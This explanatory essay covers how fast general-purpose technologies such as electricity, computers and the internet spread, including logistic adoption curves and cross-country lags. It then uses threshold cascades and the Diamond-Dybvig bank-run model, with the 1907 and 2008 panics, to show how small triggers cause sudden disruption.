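# Small triggers, fast disruption and the speed at which general-purpose technologies spread

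## General-purpose technologies, adoption and triggers: the basic ideas

One event can halt an industry or wipe out the value of an asset within days, while a major invention may take decades to raise a country's output. In March 2000, staff put out a fire at a Philips chip plant in Albuquerque, New Mexico, before the fire brigade arrived. The damage still closed production for months and left the Swedish company Ericsson an estimated 7 million mobile phones short, according to *The problem with mobile phones*, part of Ericsson's own company history. Electricity is an example of slow change. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, but electricity did not greatly raise productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) in American factories until the 1920s.

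Different researchers study the two kinds of case and use different terms. Economic historians who study electricity write about general-purpose technologies and diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of its possible users. Central bankers and others who study sudden breakdowns write about triggers and vulnerabilities.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these three characteristics in 1995, and Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, looked for ways to measure each of them. They assessed pervasiveness by the technology's share of horsepower or capital in each industry, improvement by falling prices, and the power to prompt inventions by such measures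 as counts of patents and trademarks.

The last mark, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called innovational complementarity, means that progress in the general technology makes research and redesign more productive in the industries that use it. A factory owner who bought an electric motor saved some energy, but gained more by redesigning the factory around the motor. Such gains can be very large, but they arrive only after people in the industries using the technology have made inventions of their own.

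Most lists of general-purpose technologies include steam, electricity and computing, and Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, pairs each with one of three industrial revolutions. They do not meet the three marks equally well. Steam improved enormously, and an engine of the early twentieth century burned about 2 pounds of coal for the same work that took 30 pounds before James Watt's engines. But Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that as late as 1870 mining and cotton textiles used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farming and most services hardly used it. Electricity spread most evenly, and all fifteen manufacturing industries in Jovanovic and Rousseau's data adopted it at about the same time. Computing leads on the other two marks, because its price fell at least 100 times faster than electricity's had and patenting surged more strongly.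 But it spread unevenly. Computers and software made up more than 5 per cent of capital in some industries by 1975, while other industries made no serious use of them until after 1985.

Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each defining trait to some degree, so the definition does not sharply separate general-purpose technologies from others. Other economists have used looser criteria and produced long lists that include lasers, the factory system and chemical engineering. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand" and would treat many of these technologies as offshoots of a few deeper breakthroughs.

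The test of pervasiveness is also hard to apply before a technology has spread. In 1830, sixty-one years after Watt's patent, British steam engines had only just caught up with water power and made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. An observer applying the test that year would probably have concluded that steam was not a general-purpose technology. Kishtainy's judgement that AI is likely to be another general-purpose technology has the same problem, because it is partly a forecast of how far AI will spread.

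### Four events with four dates

Statements about how long a technology "took" often fail to distinguish four events: its invention, its first use, its widespread use, and a measurable effect on output. Electricity shows how far apart these can be. Edison and Joseph Swan each made a usable light bulb in the late 1870s. First use followed within a few years. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors were driving some factory machinery about two years after the generating stations of 1881. Widespread use took much longer. Electric motors supplied well under half of one per cent of factory horsepower at the end of the 1880s and roughly 5 per cent in 1899, according to David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. David and Wright put the share at just over 50 per cent in 1919.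 The effect on output came in the following decade. Manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades.

The length of the wait therefore depends on the starting date. The productivity surge from electricity began forty years after Edison's bulb of 1879. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894, when electricity supplied about 1 per cent of the horsepower in the median industry, which shortens the wait to twenty-five years. Computing has the same ambiguity. A mainframe predicted the winner of the 1952 American presidential election, and Intel produced the first microprocessor in 1971. American productivity growth quickened only from about 1997, forty-five years after the election and twenty-six after the microprocessor.

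Steam was slower by any measure. Crafts estimated that Watt's engine had its main effect on British growth after about 80 years. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), the journal version of the same study, dates the peak to about a hundred years after the invention. Computing looks quick by comparison. Crafts estimated that it added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to Britain's in any period. During those years, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

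The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Intensity of use is how much adopters use a technology, as distinct from whether they use it at all. Hybrid corn, a cross-bred seed that yielded some 15 to 20 per cent more than older varieties, shows why the distinction matters. Almost no farmer in Iowa planted all of his corn land with it in the first year he tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried the seed was well above the share of corn land planted with it. Surveys that record only whether people use a technology overstate the extent of its use in the same way.

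Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on work with Sayash Kapoor, divide the path of AI in a similar way, with a different measure for each stage. Benchmarks measure the methods, "uplift studies" (trials of how much a product helps the people using it) measure the products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure the later stage in which organisations adapt. Progress on one measure is weak evidence of progress on the next. For example, Narayanan points out that an AI model can pass the bar exam, but answering bar exam questions is not what lawyers do at work.

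### The S-shaped curve

The corn figures come from the economist Zvi Griliches, whose studies set the pattern for measuring diffusion. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same type of curve to adoption in each American state and farming district. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, showed that almost everywhere adoption began slowly, sped up until about the halfway point and then slowed again. This is the S-shaped curve, and the usual formula for it is the logistic function:

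s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

Here s(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by year t, and K is the ceiling at which that share levels off. The midpoint m is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and b sets the speed. Long before m, the exponential term is very large and s is close to zero. In year m the term equals 1, so s is K/2. Long after m, the term shrinks towards zero and s approaches K.

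The time from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling follows directly. Adoption stands at 10 per cent of K when the exponential term equals 9, which happens ln(9)/b years before the midpoint, and at 90 per cent when the term equals 1/9, which happens ln(9)/b years after it. The gap is 2 ln(9)/b, or about 4.4/b years. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, three values of b give these paths:

| b | Years from 1 to 10 per cent | Years from 10 to 90 per cent | Fastest yearly gain, in percentage points |
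|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 44 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 25 |

The rule matches Griliches's own statement that a slope of 1.0 takes an area from 12 to 88 per cent in four years; the formula gives 3.98. The curve also fits factory electrification. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, shares of 5 per cent in 1899 and 50 per cent in 1919 imply a b of about 0.15, so the rise from 10 to 90 per cent would take about thirty years. The same curve predicts 81 per cent for 1929, and the actual figure was nearly 80.

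The formula does not explain its own parameters. Griliches traced differences in b to profit, finding that farmers switched faster where yields were high and corn acreages large, because the same percentage gain was then worth more money. Ceilings also differed, from close to 100 per cent in most of the Corn Belt to between 30 and 60 per cent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, and he expected them to change as seeds and markets improved. In the logistic, only the passage of time drives adoption, and Griliches later wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with that. He had tried an alternative in which adoption depended directly on profitability.

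Early data can show how fast a technology is growing, but they are little help in forecasting its ceiling. While s is small, the formula reduces to roughly K × exp(b(t − m)), which is exponential growth. A high ceiling with a late midpoint then gives almost the same numbers as a low ceiling with an early one.

The curve also helps to explain why the effect on output comes late. Suppose a technology cuts costs by a fixed amount at each firm that adopts it. The saving added each year depends on how many firms switch that year, and that number peaks at the midpoint of the curve. Average costs have already fallen by then, so the proportional gain peaks slightly later. David notes that a cost-saving technology generally has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after diffusion passes 50 per cent, and American factories passed that mark just as the productivity surge of the 1920s began.

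### Triggers and vulnerabilities

These ideas about adoption don't apply to the fire in Albuquerque, which had no adopters and no ceiling. The study of financial crises offers a more useful distinction. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, Bernanke (2012), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, separated the triggers of the 2007–09 crisis from the vulnerabilities. Triggers were the particular events that touched off the crisis, and vulnerabilities were the weaknesses already present in the financial system that spread and amplified the first losses. His example of a trigger was the trouble in subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with poor credit. Losses on them ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but global stock markets sometimes lose more than that on paper in one day without obvious harm.

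The size of a trigger is a poor guide to the damage it does. Bernanke's best evidence for this is a comparison of two falls in asset prices. The fall in dot-com share prices at the start of the 2000s destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, and a short, mild recession followed. The fall in American house prices destroyed nearly $7 trillion, and much of that came after the worst of the financial crisis. He attributes the difference to who held the losses. Many kinds of investor shared the dot-com losses, whereas the mortgage losses fell heavily on a small number of banks and securities firms that had borrowed a great deal, much of it short-term.

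The fire supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale. Ericsson's Finnish rival Nokia bought chips from the same plant but, according to a business-school case study by Walker and Wilson, lost no phone production. Both companies faced the same fire, so the difference must come from how each had prepared and responded.

One objection is that the distinction between triggers and vulnerabilities is too easy to apply afterwards, when any weakness that made things worse can be called a vulnerability. Bernanke himself notes that standard market indicators largely failed to forecast how sharply conditions would deteriorate in 2008. The distinction is still useful in practice. The monitoring framework in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) separates shocks, its word for triggers, from vulnerabilities and treats shocks as inherently hard to predict. That leaves vulnerabilities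 as what supervisors can hope to find in advance.

### Stopping, repricing and building

The fire stopped an existing activity, and the dot-com crash repriced one. Stopping and repricing can both happen fast because nobody has to make anything first. A production line halts when one essential part runs out, and a share price falls as soon as enough holders want to sell.

According to David, a general-purpose technology such as electricity needs new plant, skills, forms of organisation, regulation and habits, which typically take decades to put in place. These are complementary investments, meaning the redesign, training, buildings and software a technology needs before it yields a return. Many of them have to be ready together, and some of the money goes into unsuccessful experiments, so productivity may even fall for a while.

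A single technology can have both slow and fast effects. Mechanised weaving needed new factories, but it also cut the price of hand-woven cloth. In Kishtainy's account, this left the hand-loom weavers of mid-nineteenth-century Manchester working 18-hour days as their wages collapsed. Investors can revalue a company on news of an invention years before its customers reorganise to use it.

Which of the two kinds of speed applies to a new technology depends on how much of its effect comes from halting or undercutting what people already do, and how much has to wait until firms have built something around it. Knowing that a technology is general-purpose, or how many people have tried it, is not enough to determine this.

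## How fast electricity, the internet and mobile phones spread

The internet reached about 40 per cent of American households faster than electricity did. The same household data give a speed either eight times or one and a half times as fast, depending on the years from which the count starts. Any comparison of speed also depends on the unit counted, whether it measures any use or the amount of use, and the level treated as full adoption.

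### Four choices behind a comparison

Start dates differ because a technology rarely begins on one day. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) distinguish a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. In computing, these were the microprocessor in 1971, the first mass-market personal computers in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. For electricity, they date the breakthrough to 1879–82, from Edison's lamp to his Pearl Street power station in New York, and the first usable product to the Niagara transmission line of 1896.

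Researchers choose different start dates for the same technology. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and similar rights), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) date the personal computer from 1973 and the internet from 1983. Esposito and Zhang date the internet from 1995, when it opened to commerce. Fink and colleagues also date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although electric cars were on the roads before 1900.

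The unit of measurement matters because a technology can be present in a place long before most people there use it. The country-level studies count a country as having adopted electricity once anyone there uses it. By that definition the United States adopted it in 1882, but forty years later only about 40 per cent of American homes had electric service. Household counts are also incomplete, since a home with five people and one computer counts the same as a home with five computers. Esposito and Zhang add that adoption by firms lagged use by workers for both electricity and the personal computer.

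A count of adopters also leaves out how intensively they use a technology, as it did with hybrid corn. Researchers measure intensity by, for example, kilowatt-hours or computers per person. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that such measures do not follow the S-shaped curve. One likely reason is that kilowatt-hours per person have no fixed limit, whereas a share of households cannot exceed 100 per cent. They also found that countries differ about five times more in their levels of adoption than in income per head.

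The assumed maximum share of users can change the measured speed of adoption as much as the start date does. In Census Bureau surveys collected by Esposito and Zhang, the share of employed Americans using a computer at work rose from 25 per cent in 1984 to 37 per cent in 1989, 46 per cent in 1993 and 56 per cent in 2003. If every worker is a possible user, adoption reached the halfway mark of 50 per cent in about 1997, twenty years after the first mass-market machines. If only 60 per cent of jobs would ever involve a computer, the halfway mark is 30 per cent, which adoption passed in about 1986, after nine years.

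### Adoption lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010) set out the standard method for comparing countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*. They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. Their 2008 draft, which covered the same technologies and countries, gave 47 years. In both versions, countries adopted newer technologies sooner after invention.

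These lags are estimates that the researchers infer from a curve, and not dates that somebody looked up in an archive. In a simplified form of the equation that Fink and colleagues use, the amount of a technology that a country uses in year t follows

log(use) = a + g × t + c × ln(t − v − D)

Here v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − v − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The constant a sets the level of use, g is a steady trend, and c sets how strongly use climbs after arrival. The full version also accounts for the country's income.

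The lag can be estimated because the last term adds c/(t − v − D) to growth each year, an amount that shrinks over time. For a technology invented in 1900 that reached one country in 1910 and another in 1960, the term adds c/60 to growth in the first country and c/10 in the second in 1970. Use grows faster in the second country, but that growth also slows more sharply, and the researchers use the slowing to estimate the year of arrival. A longer lag moves the whole curve to the right, while a lower intensity of use moves it down. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Comin and Mestieri, added intensity of use to the model and estimated it for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

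*The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* gives some visual support for a common curve. It plots landline calls relative to output for the United States, Australia, Japan, Malawi, Pakistan and Burkina Faso, and the six lines look roughly like one curve shifted sideways and up or down.

Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and added electric cars, solar and wind power and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G). The average lag is 41 years across all the technologies, 49 for electricity, 14 each for mobile phones and personal computers, and 6 for the internet. Lags vary widely between countries. For electricity, the lag is 19 years or less in a tenth of countries and 71 years or more in another tenth.

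Technologies invented later do not always reach new countries quickly. The paper dates mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars all to 1973, yet electric cars took 37 years on average to reach a new country. Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies alone accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation in these lags, and differences between countries alone for about 28 per cent.

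The method also sometimes places a technology's arrival before its invention. Fink and colleagues discard any estimate that does so by more than ten years, along with statistically imprecise estimates, which leaves only 57 per cent of the country and technology pairs. They keep 43 of 45 estimates for the internet, but only 49 of 139 for the telephone and 23 of 110 for 2G. The telephone's average lag of 51 years is therefore based on about a third of the countries with telephone data.

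Fink and colleagues report that the average lag fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. If those dates refer to the year of invention, the second figure does not match their own estimates. Only 3G and 4G date from after 2000, and their average lags are 7 years and 2 years. Counting every surviving estimate equally, the average lag is about 55 years for technologies invented before 1950 and 16 or 17 years for those invented since, so the 15-year figure probably covers the whole period since 1950. Lags have clearly fallen, by a factor of about three between the two groups.

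The internet reached developing countries far sooner after its invention than electricity did, but on the paper's measure they used it at only about 44 per cent of the intensity of rich countries, compared with about 46 per cent for electricity. Mobile networks are the main exception, as the gap in use between rich and developing countries is small or even reversed.

### Where a ratio of sixty comes from

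*Does technology spread faster than ever before?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a summary for general readers, reports that steamships took 117 years to spread around the world and 4G took 2, a ratio of 58.5. The working paper gives 119 years for steamships, which raises the ratio to 59.5. A claim of "more than 60 times faster" rounds these ratios up. The rounding of the 4G figure matters even more. An average of 2 years could stand for anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so the working paper's ratio could lie anywhere between about 48 and 79.

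The ratio also compares the two ends of the list. It is about 8 for electricity against the internet, and 3.5 for electricity against mobile phones. A fairer summary uses all the technologies. Fink and colleagues fitted a trend in which the lag shortens by about 1.1 per cent for each later year of invention. Over the 221 years between their dates for ships (1788) and 4G (2009), that trend cuts the lag to about a twelfth.

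Even the twelvefold figure probably overstates how much faster recent inventions spread, because slow adopters of a new technology have not had time to enter the data. The 4G figures end in 2023, so no country can show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that still had no 4G then are left out of the average. Late adopters of ships had more than two centuries to enter the data and raise the average, and a tenth of countries have estimated lags of 180 years.

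The two technologies also differ in kind, because 4G was a new generation of a service that countries already had. Fink and colleagues measure its spread by how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. If they had treated all generations of mobile telephony as one technology dating from 1973, its lag would be 14 years.

Most importantly, both numbers describe when a technology arrives in a country. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the opening chapter of its 2026 report on the subject, explains that adoption lags "do not show how quickly that technology spreads within the country". Evidence from one country suggests that spread within it has accelerated much less. The chapter describes a study by Christophe Van den Bulte of 31 electrical household goods that went on sale in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a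 product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s, that time had roughly halved.

*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found a similar change in a longer set of American household data. On its fitted trend, the time for a technology to reach 70 per cent of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. The time to reach 10 per cent did not clearly fall, so adoption sped up mainly after that point. The fit includes only technologies that reached 70 per cent, so it leaves out the internet, which was still below that level when its data stopped in 2005.

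WIPO's more popular accounts blur the distinction between a technology's arrival and its spread, and their numbers vary. WIPO's short video *Main Findings on the World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) gives four decades for the telegraph to reach the world, 25 years for the telephone and 7 for the internet, while the working paper gives 51, 51 and 6. The summary of WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) charts generative AI beside the other technologies, though according to WIPO's chapter the analysis of lags excludes it for lack of long-run data. In the phrase "days rather than decades" in WIPO's press release, "days" refers to the time a digital service takes to become available to users in nearly every country.

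### American homes and workplaces

Long data series on both homes and workplaces in the United States allow a closer comparison. The table below shows how many years each technology took to reach a given share of use. For electricity, "at work" means the share of factory horsepower that electric motors supplied. For the personal computer and the internet, it means the share of employed adults who used them in their jobs.

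| Technology and start date | 10% at work | 25% at work | 50% at work | About 40% of US homes | Average lag across countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, from Pearl Street (1882) | 22 | about 30 | 37 | 40 | 49 |
| Electricity, from Niagara (1896) | 8 | about 15 | 23 | 26 | 35 |
| Personal computer (1977) | under 7 | 7 | about 20 | 22 | 14 |
| Internet (1995) | under 3 | 5 | over 8 | 5 | 6 |
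| Mobile phone (1973) | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure | 14 |

Esposito and Zhang took the household figures from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey and, for electricity, from series S108 of *Historical Statistics*, the government's collection of long-run data. They matched the technologies when each had reached between 39 and 45 per cent of households, which was 1922 for electric service, 1999 for the personal computer and 2000 for internet access.

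The work figures for computers and the internet come from the same Census surveys. The 50 per cent entry for computers is interpolated linearly between the 1993 and 2003 surveys. Internet use at work was 16 per cent in 1997, 26 per cent in 2000 and 42 per cent in both 2001 and 2003, so it had not reached half of workers after eight years. Esposito and Zhang report that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power in 1904, and David and Wright put the share at just over half in 1919. The 25 per cent entry for electricity comes from the logistic curve fitted earlier to factory electrification, which also gives 10 per cent in 1904.

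Only the last column covers the world. Its lags are measured from the invention dates in the working paper, which are 1973 for the personal computer and 1983 for the internet. Moving electricity's start to 1896 shortens its average lag by 14 years, because each country's year of arrival stays the same.

Mobile phones fit this table badly, partly because it counts households and a phone belongs to a person. For 2G, 3G and 4G, Fink and colleagues used data from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, which count the people a network covers. According to WIPO's chapter, 5G coverage reached half of the world's population in less than five years. That shows how fast operators installed equipment, but some of the people covered may not use 5G.

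Electricity spread slowly mainly in its early years. It took 22 years after the Pearl Street power station opened to reach a tenth of factory power, then only 15 more to reach half. Measuring the time between two levels of adoption avoids the argument over when a technology began. On that measure, electric motors spread faster than computers. They went from 25 to 50 per cent of factory power in about eight years, while computers took about thirteen to go from 25 to 50 per cent of workers. The comparison is rough because a share of horsepower is not a share of people, and a few large factories could raise the horsepower share quickly. It is still evidence against the idea that electricity spread slowly at every stage.

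### Dating electricity from 1882 or 1896

How quickly electricity appears to have spread depends on the starting date. Electric service reached about 40 per cent of American homes in 1922, 40 years after Pearl Street opened and 26 years after the Niagara line. The personal computer took 22 years, so electricity took nearly twice as long if counted from Pearl Street but only four years longer if counted from Niagara.

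Electricity remains the slowest of the three technologies on either date, as long as the personal computer starts in 1977. The ranking changes if the computer's date moves too:

| Start of electricity | Start of the personal computer | Years to about 40% of homes | Slower technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Street, 1882 | First mass-market machines, 1977 | 40 against 22 | Electricity |
| Pearl Street, 1882 | Microprocessor, 1971 | 40 against 28 | Electricity |
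| Niagara, 1896 | First mass-market machines, 1977 | 26 against 22 | Electricity |
| Niagara, 1896 | Fink and colleagues' date, 1973 | 26 against 26 | Neither |
| Niagara, 1896 | Microprocessor, 1971 | 26 against 28 | Personal computer |

Electricity spread more slowly than the computer, whether both are measured from their breakthroughs or from their first products. Electricity comes out ahead only when it is measured from a late starting date and the computer from an early one. The order is therefore fairly certain, but the size of the gap is not.

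The internet's lead over electricity depends even more on the start dates chosen. The internet reached the same share of homes 5 years after 1995, or 17 years after 1983. Electricity took 40 years from Pearl Street, or 26 from Niagara. Electricity therefore took eight times as long as the internet when counted from Pearl Street and 1995, but about one and a half times as long when counted from Niagara and 1983.

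Electricity's spread can reasonably be dated from either the Niagara line or Pearl Street. The Niagara line showed that a distant station could supply a city, and most homes came to depend on that kind of transmission. But Pearl Street sold electric light to paying customers from 1882, which makes it the closer match to a computer that people could buy in a shop in 1977. Counting from 1882, the comparison is 40 years for electricity against 22 for the computer. According to Epoch AI, electricity took about four decades to go from nothing to 70 per cent of American households, but it had reached only about 40 per cent four decades after Pearl Street, so Epoch AI must be counting from a later date.

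### Years to 50 million users

A popular kind of chart ranks technologies by how many years they took to reach 50 million users, rather than a percentage of the population. That number is a very different share of the population at different times. In 1900 the United States had about 76 million people, so 50 million users would have been about two-thirds of the country. In a world of 8 billion people, 50 million is about 0.6 per cent.

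The S-shaped curve can be used to calculate how much a count of years to 50 million users distorts comparisons of speed. If two technologies follow logistic curves with the same speed (b = 0.4) and the same midpoint year, they reach any given share of their possible users at the same time. Suppose one has a ceiling of 60 million users and the other a ceiling of 5 billion. The smaller one reaches 50 million users, 83 per cent of its ceiling, four years after the midpoint. The larger one reaches 50 million at 1 per cent of its ceiling, about eleven and a half years before the midpoint. A chart of years to 50 million users would show the larger one more than fifteen years ahead, although the two spread at the same speed.

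Many such charts also mix technologies with single products. Epoch AI compares ChatGPT's two months to 100 million users with the times for Instagram, Spotify and Netflix, all services that people reached on devices and connections they already had. The definition of a user can differ too. Epoch AI notes that the figure for the game Pokémon Go is for downloads, while ChatGPT's is for monthly users.

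In his *Foreword* to the WIPO report, the agency's director general, Daren Tang (2026), compares ChatGPT's 100 million users "in just a month" with the decades the telegraph took to spread worldwide. The telegraph figure is an adoption lag, so the comparable figure for ChatGPT is the few days it took to gain users in virtually every country.

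## Runs and sell-offs: when people act on what they expect others to do

Depositors can empty a bank within a day, and shareholders can cut a company's value by a sixth in an afternoon. Each person acts partly on what they expect others to do, so a small event can have a very large effect.

### One changed person in a crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) sets out a simple model of such decisions. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. The paper's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. This is a cascade, a chain in which each person affected causes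 others to be affected.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody joins, and the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, although they are almost identical.

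The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people riot until the standard deviation (a measure of spread) reaches roughly 12.2. Past that point, the number jumps to nearly 100, although the average is still 25.

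Chance can have the same effect. Granovetter imagined a city where 1 per cent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and where crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 per cent of those crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody would riot. Another 14 per cent or so would contain one such person but nobody willing to join a lone rioter. About half the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds.

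Some of this fragility comes from the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, dropped it and gave each person a probability of taking part:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already taking part, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. At m = 0.2, people depart from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average. In a crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the formula then implies that almost four people join before anyone has acted, so one missing threshold no longer stops the riot. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in individuals made the group's behaviour easier to predict. Their result weakens the example in which changing one person stops the riot, but not the broader point, which they accept, that a cascade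 can stall far short of what most members of a group want.

Granovetter's 1978 article did not test his model against data, and nobody can know people's thresholds in advance. He suggested applying the model to cases from strikes to the adoption of inventions. For inventions, the same reasoning leads to the idea of a tipping point.

### Why a sound bank can fail

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money for years. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) shows how this alone exposes a healthy bank to a run. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) reworks the model as an example with 100 depositors who have $1 each.

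In a simple example, 100 people each have $1 to invest. The investment pays $2 after two periods, but only $1 if the owner cashes it in after one. Twenty-five of the people will need their money after one period, and nobody knows beforehand who. People who invest alone therefore end up with either $1 or $2.

The bank pools the $100 and offers $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one period and about $1.81 to anyone who waits for two. On average a depositor gets $1.68, less than the $1.75 from investing alone. People who dislike risk accept the lower average because they do better if they turn out to need the money early. If only the 25 depositors who need their money early withdraw after one period, the bank cashes in $32 of its investments, the remaining $68 doubles to $136, and the other 75 depositors get $1.81 each.

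The weak point is that the bank has promised $1.28 on demand to 100 people, while its investments would fetch only $100 if it cashed them all in at once. Every early withdrawal above 25 leaves less for those who wait:

| Depositors who withdraw early | Investments the bank must cash in | Payment to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $51.20 | $1.63 |
| 50 | $64.00 | $1.44 |
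| 56 | $71.68 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $72.96 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $89.60 | $0.69 |
| 78 | $99.84 | $0.01 |

A depositor who can wait does better by waiting as long as the last column is above $1.28, which it is until 56.25 per cent of depositors withdraw. Someone who expects more than that to withdraw does better to withdraw too, even without needing the money. Two outcomes are therefore possible with the same bank and the same investments. Only the 25 withdraw if that is what everyone expects, but if everyone expects a run, they all withdraw and the bank fails because it has to cash in investments that would have doubled.

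In Granovetter's terms, 25 of these depositors have a threshold of 0 and the other 75 have a threshold of 57. One or two extra withdrawals don't prompt others, because no one has a threshold between 0 and 57. Diamond concludes that a run on a trusted bank needs a signal that nearly all depositors see and know that others have seen. A newspaper story could be enough even if many readers know it is false, since they may expect other people to act on it. He adds that a bank would be wise to have a large lobby, to keep queues off the street.

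The bank can remove the reason to run by refusing to pay more than 25 people early. Those who wait then receive $1.81 whatever the others do. This works only if the bank knows how many people really need cash, because otherwise it shuts out some of them. Deposit insurance avoids that problem. The government promises every depositor the agreed amount whatever the others do, so nobody gains by withdrawing early. In the model, the guarantee stops runs at no cost if people believe it. Diamond argues that governments can promise this more credibly than private insurers because they can tax, but he warns that the guarantee may encourage banks to take too much risk if regulation is poor.

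Diamond and Dybvig found no way to prevent runs by changing the pay-outs alone while keeping the benefit of an ordinary deposit. A deposit that paid early withdrawers only the $1 they put in would never face a run, but it would be no better than investing on one's own. Their model doesn't explain what starts a run, which in their words "could depend on almost anything". An older view, which they trace to the economist Irving Fisher, is that depositors run because the bank's assets have lost value. Actual runs usually involve both real losses and the fear that others will withdraw.

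### 1907, 2008 and 2023

The Panic of 1907 began with an attempt to corner the shares of the United Copper Company by buying so many that anyone who had bet on a fall would have to pay the buyers' price. It failed, and the shares fell from about $60 on 15 October to about $10 at the next day's close. *The Crisis as a Classic Financial Panic* (Bernanke, 2013) describes how depositors then ran on banks connected with the speculators, F. Augustus Heinze and C. F. Morse. The New York Clearinghouse, a private association of banks, examined the banks' books, declared the banks solvent and offered support on condition that Heinze and his board resign from the bank he ran, and those runs largely stopped.

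The panic moved on to the trust companies, which took deposits like banks but did not belong to the Clearinghouse. The Knickerbocker Trust, the second-largest in the country, asked the financier J. P. Morgan for help. Morgan and his colleagues decided they could not judge in time whether the trusts were solvent, and refused. Knickerbocker paid out about $8 million in a few hours on 22 October and closed. Other trusts sold shares and called in loans to raise cash, which pushed down the stock market. Moen and Tallman write in *The Panic of 1907* that the panic turned a recession into the worst contraction in American history apart from the Great Depression.

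The copper shares cannot explain all of that. A recession had already begun in May 1907, and money was scarce in October because of the harvest. Stronger evidence is that the institutions closest to Heinze survived with the Clearinghouse's support, while trusts without it failed or came close. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that trusts also had more debt and less ready cash than banks. Tallman and Moen, in *Lessons from the Panic of 1907*, attribute this to unequal regulation, which led riskier assets to collect in the trusts. So some of the depositors' fear was reasonable.

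In September 2008, investors ran on the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund. Such funds invest in short-term debt and let investors withdraw at a steady $1 a share. The fund held $785 million of debt issued by the investment bank Lehman Brothers, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. That was little more than 1 per cent of the fund's $62 billion. After Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September, investors asked for about $40 billion back within two days. On 16 September the fund announced that its shares were worth 97 cents.

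Investors hurried because those who left early shifted their share of the loss to those who stayed. If the Lehman debt was worthless and every investor shared the loss, each share would still be worth about 98.7 cents. If half the investors had already left with a full dollar per share, each remaining share would be worth about 97.5 cents. Investors also ran from funds that had no such loss. The Commission estimated that they withdrew about $300 billion, or 14 per cent of assets, from similar funds that week. The Treasury then guaranteed money market funds, roughly as deposit insurance guarantees bank deposits.

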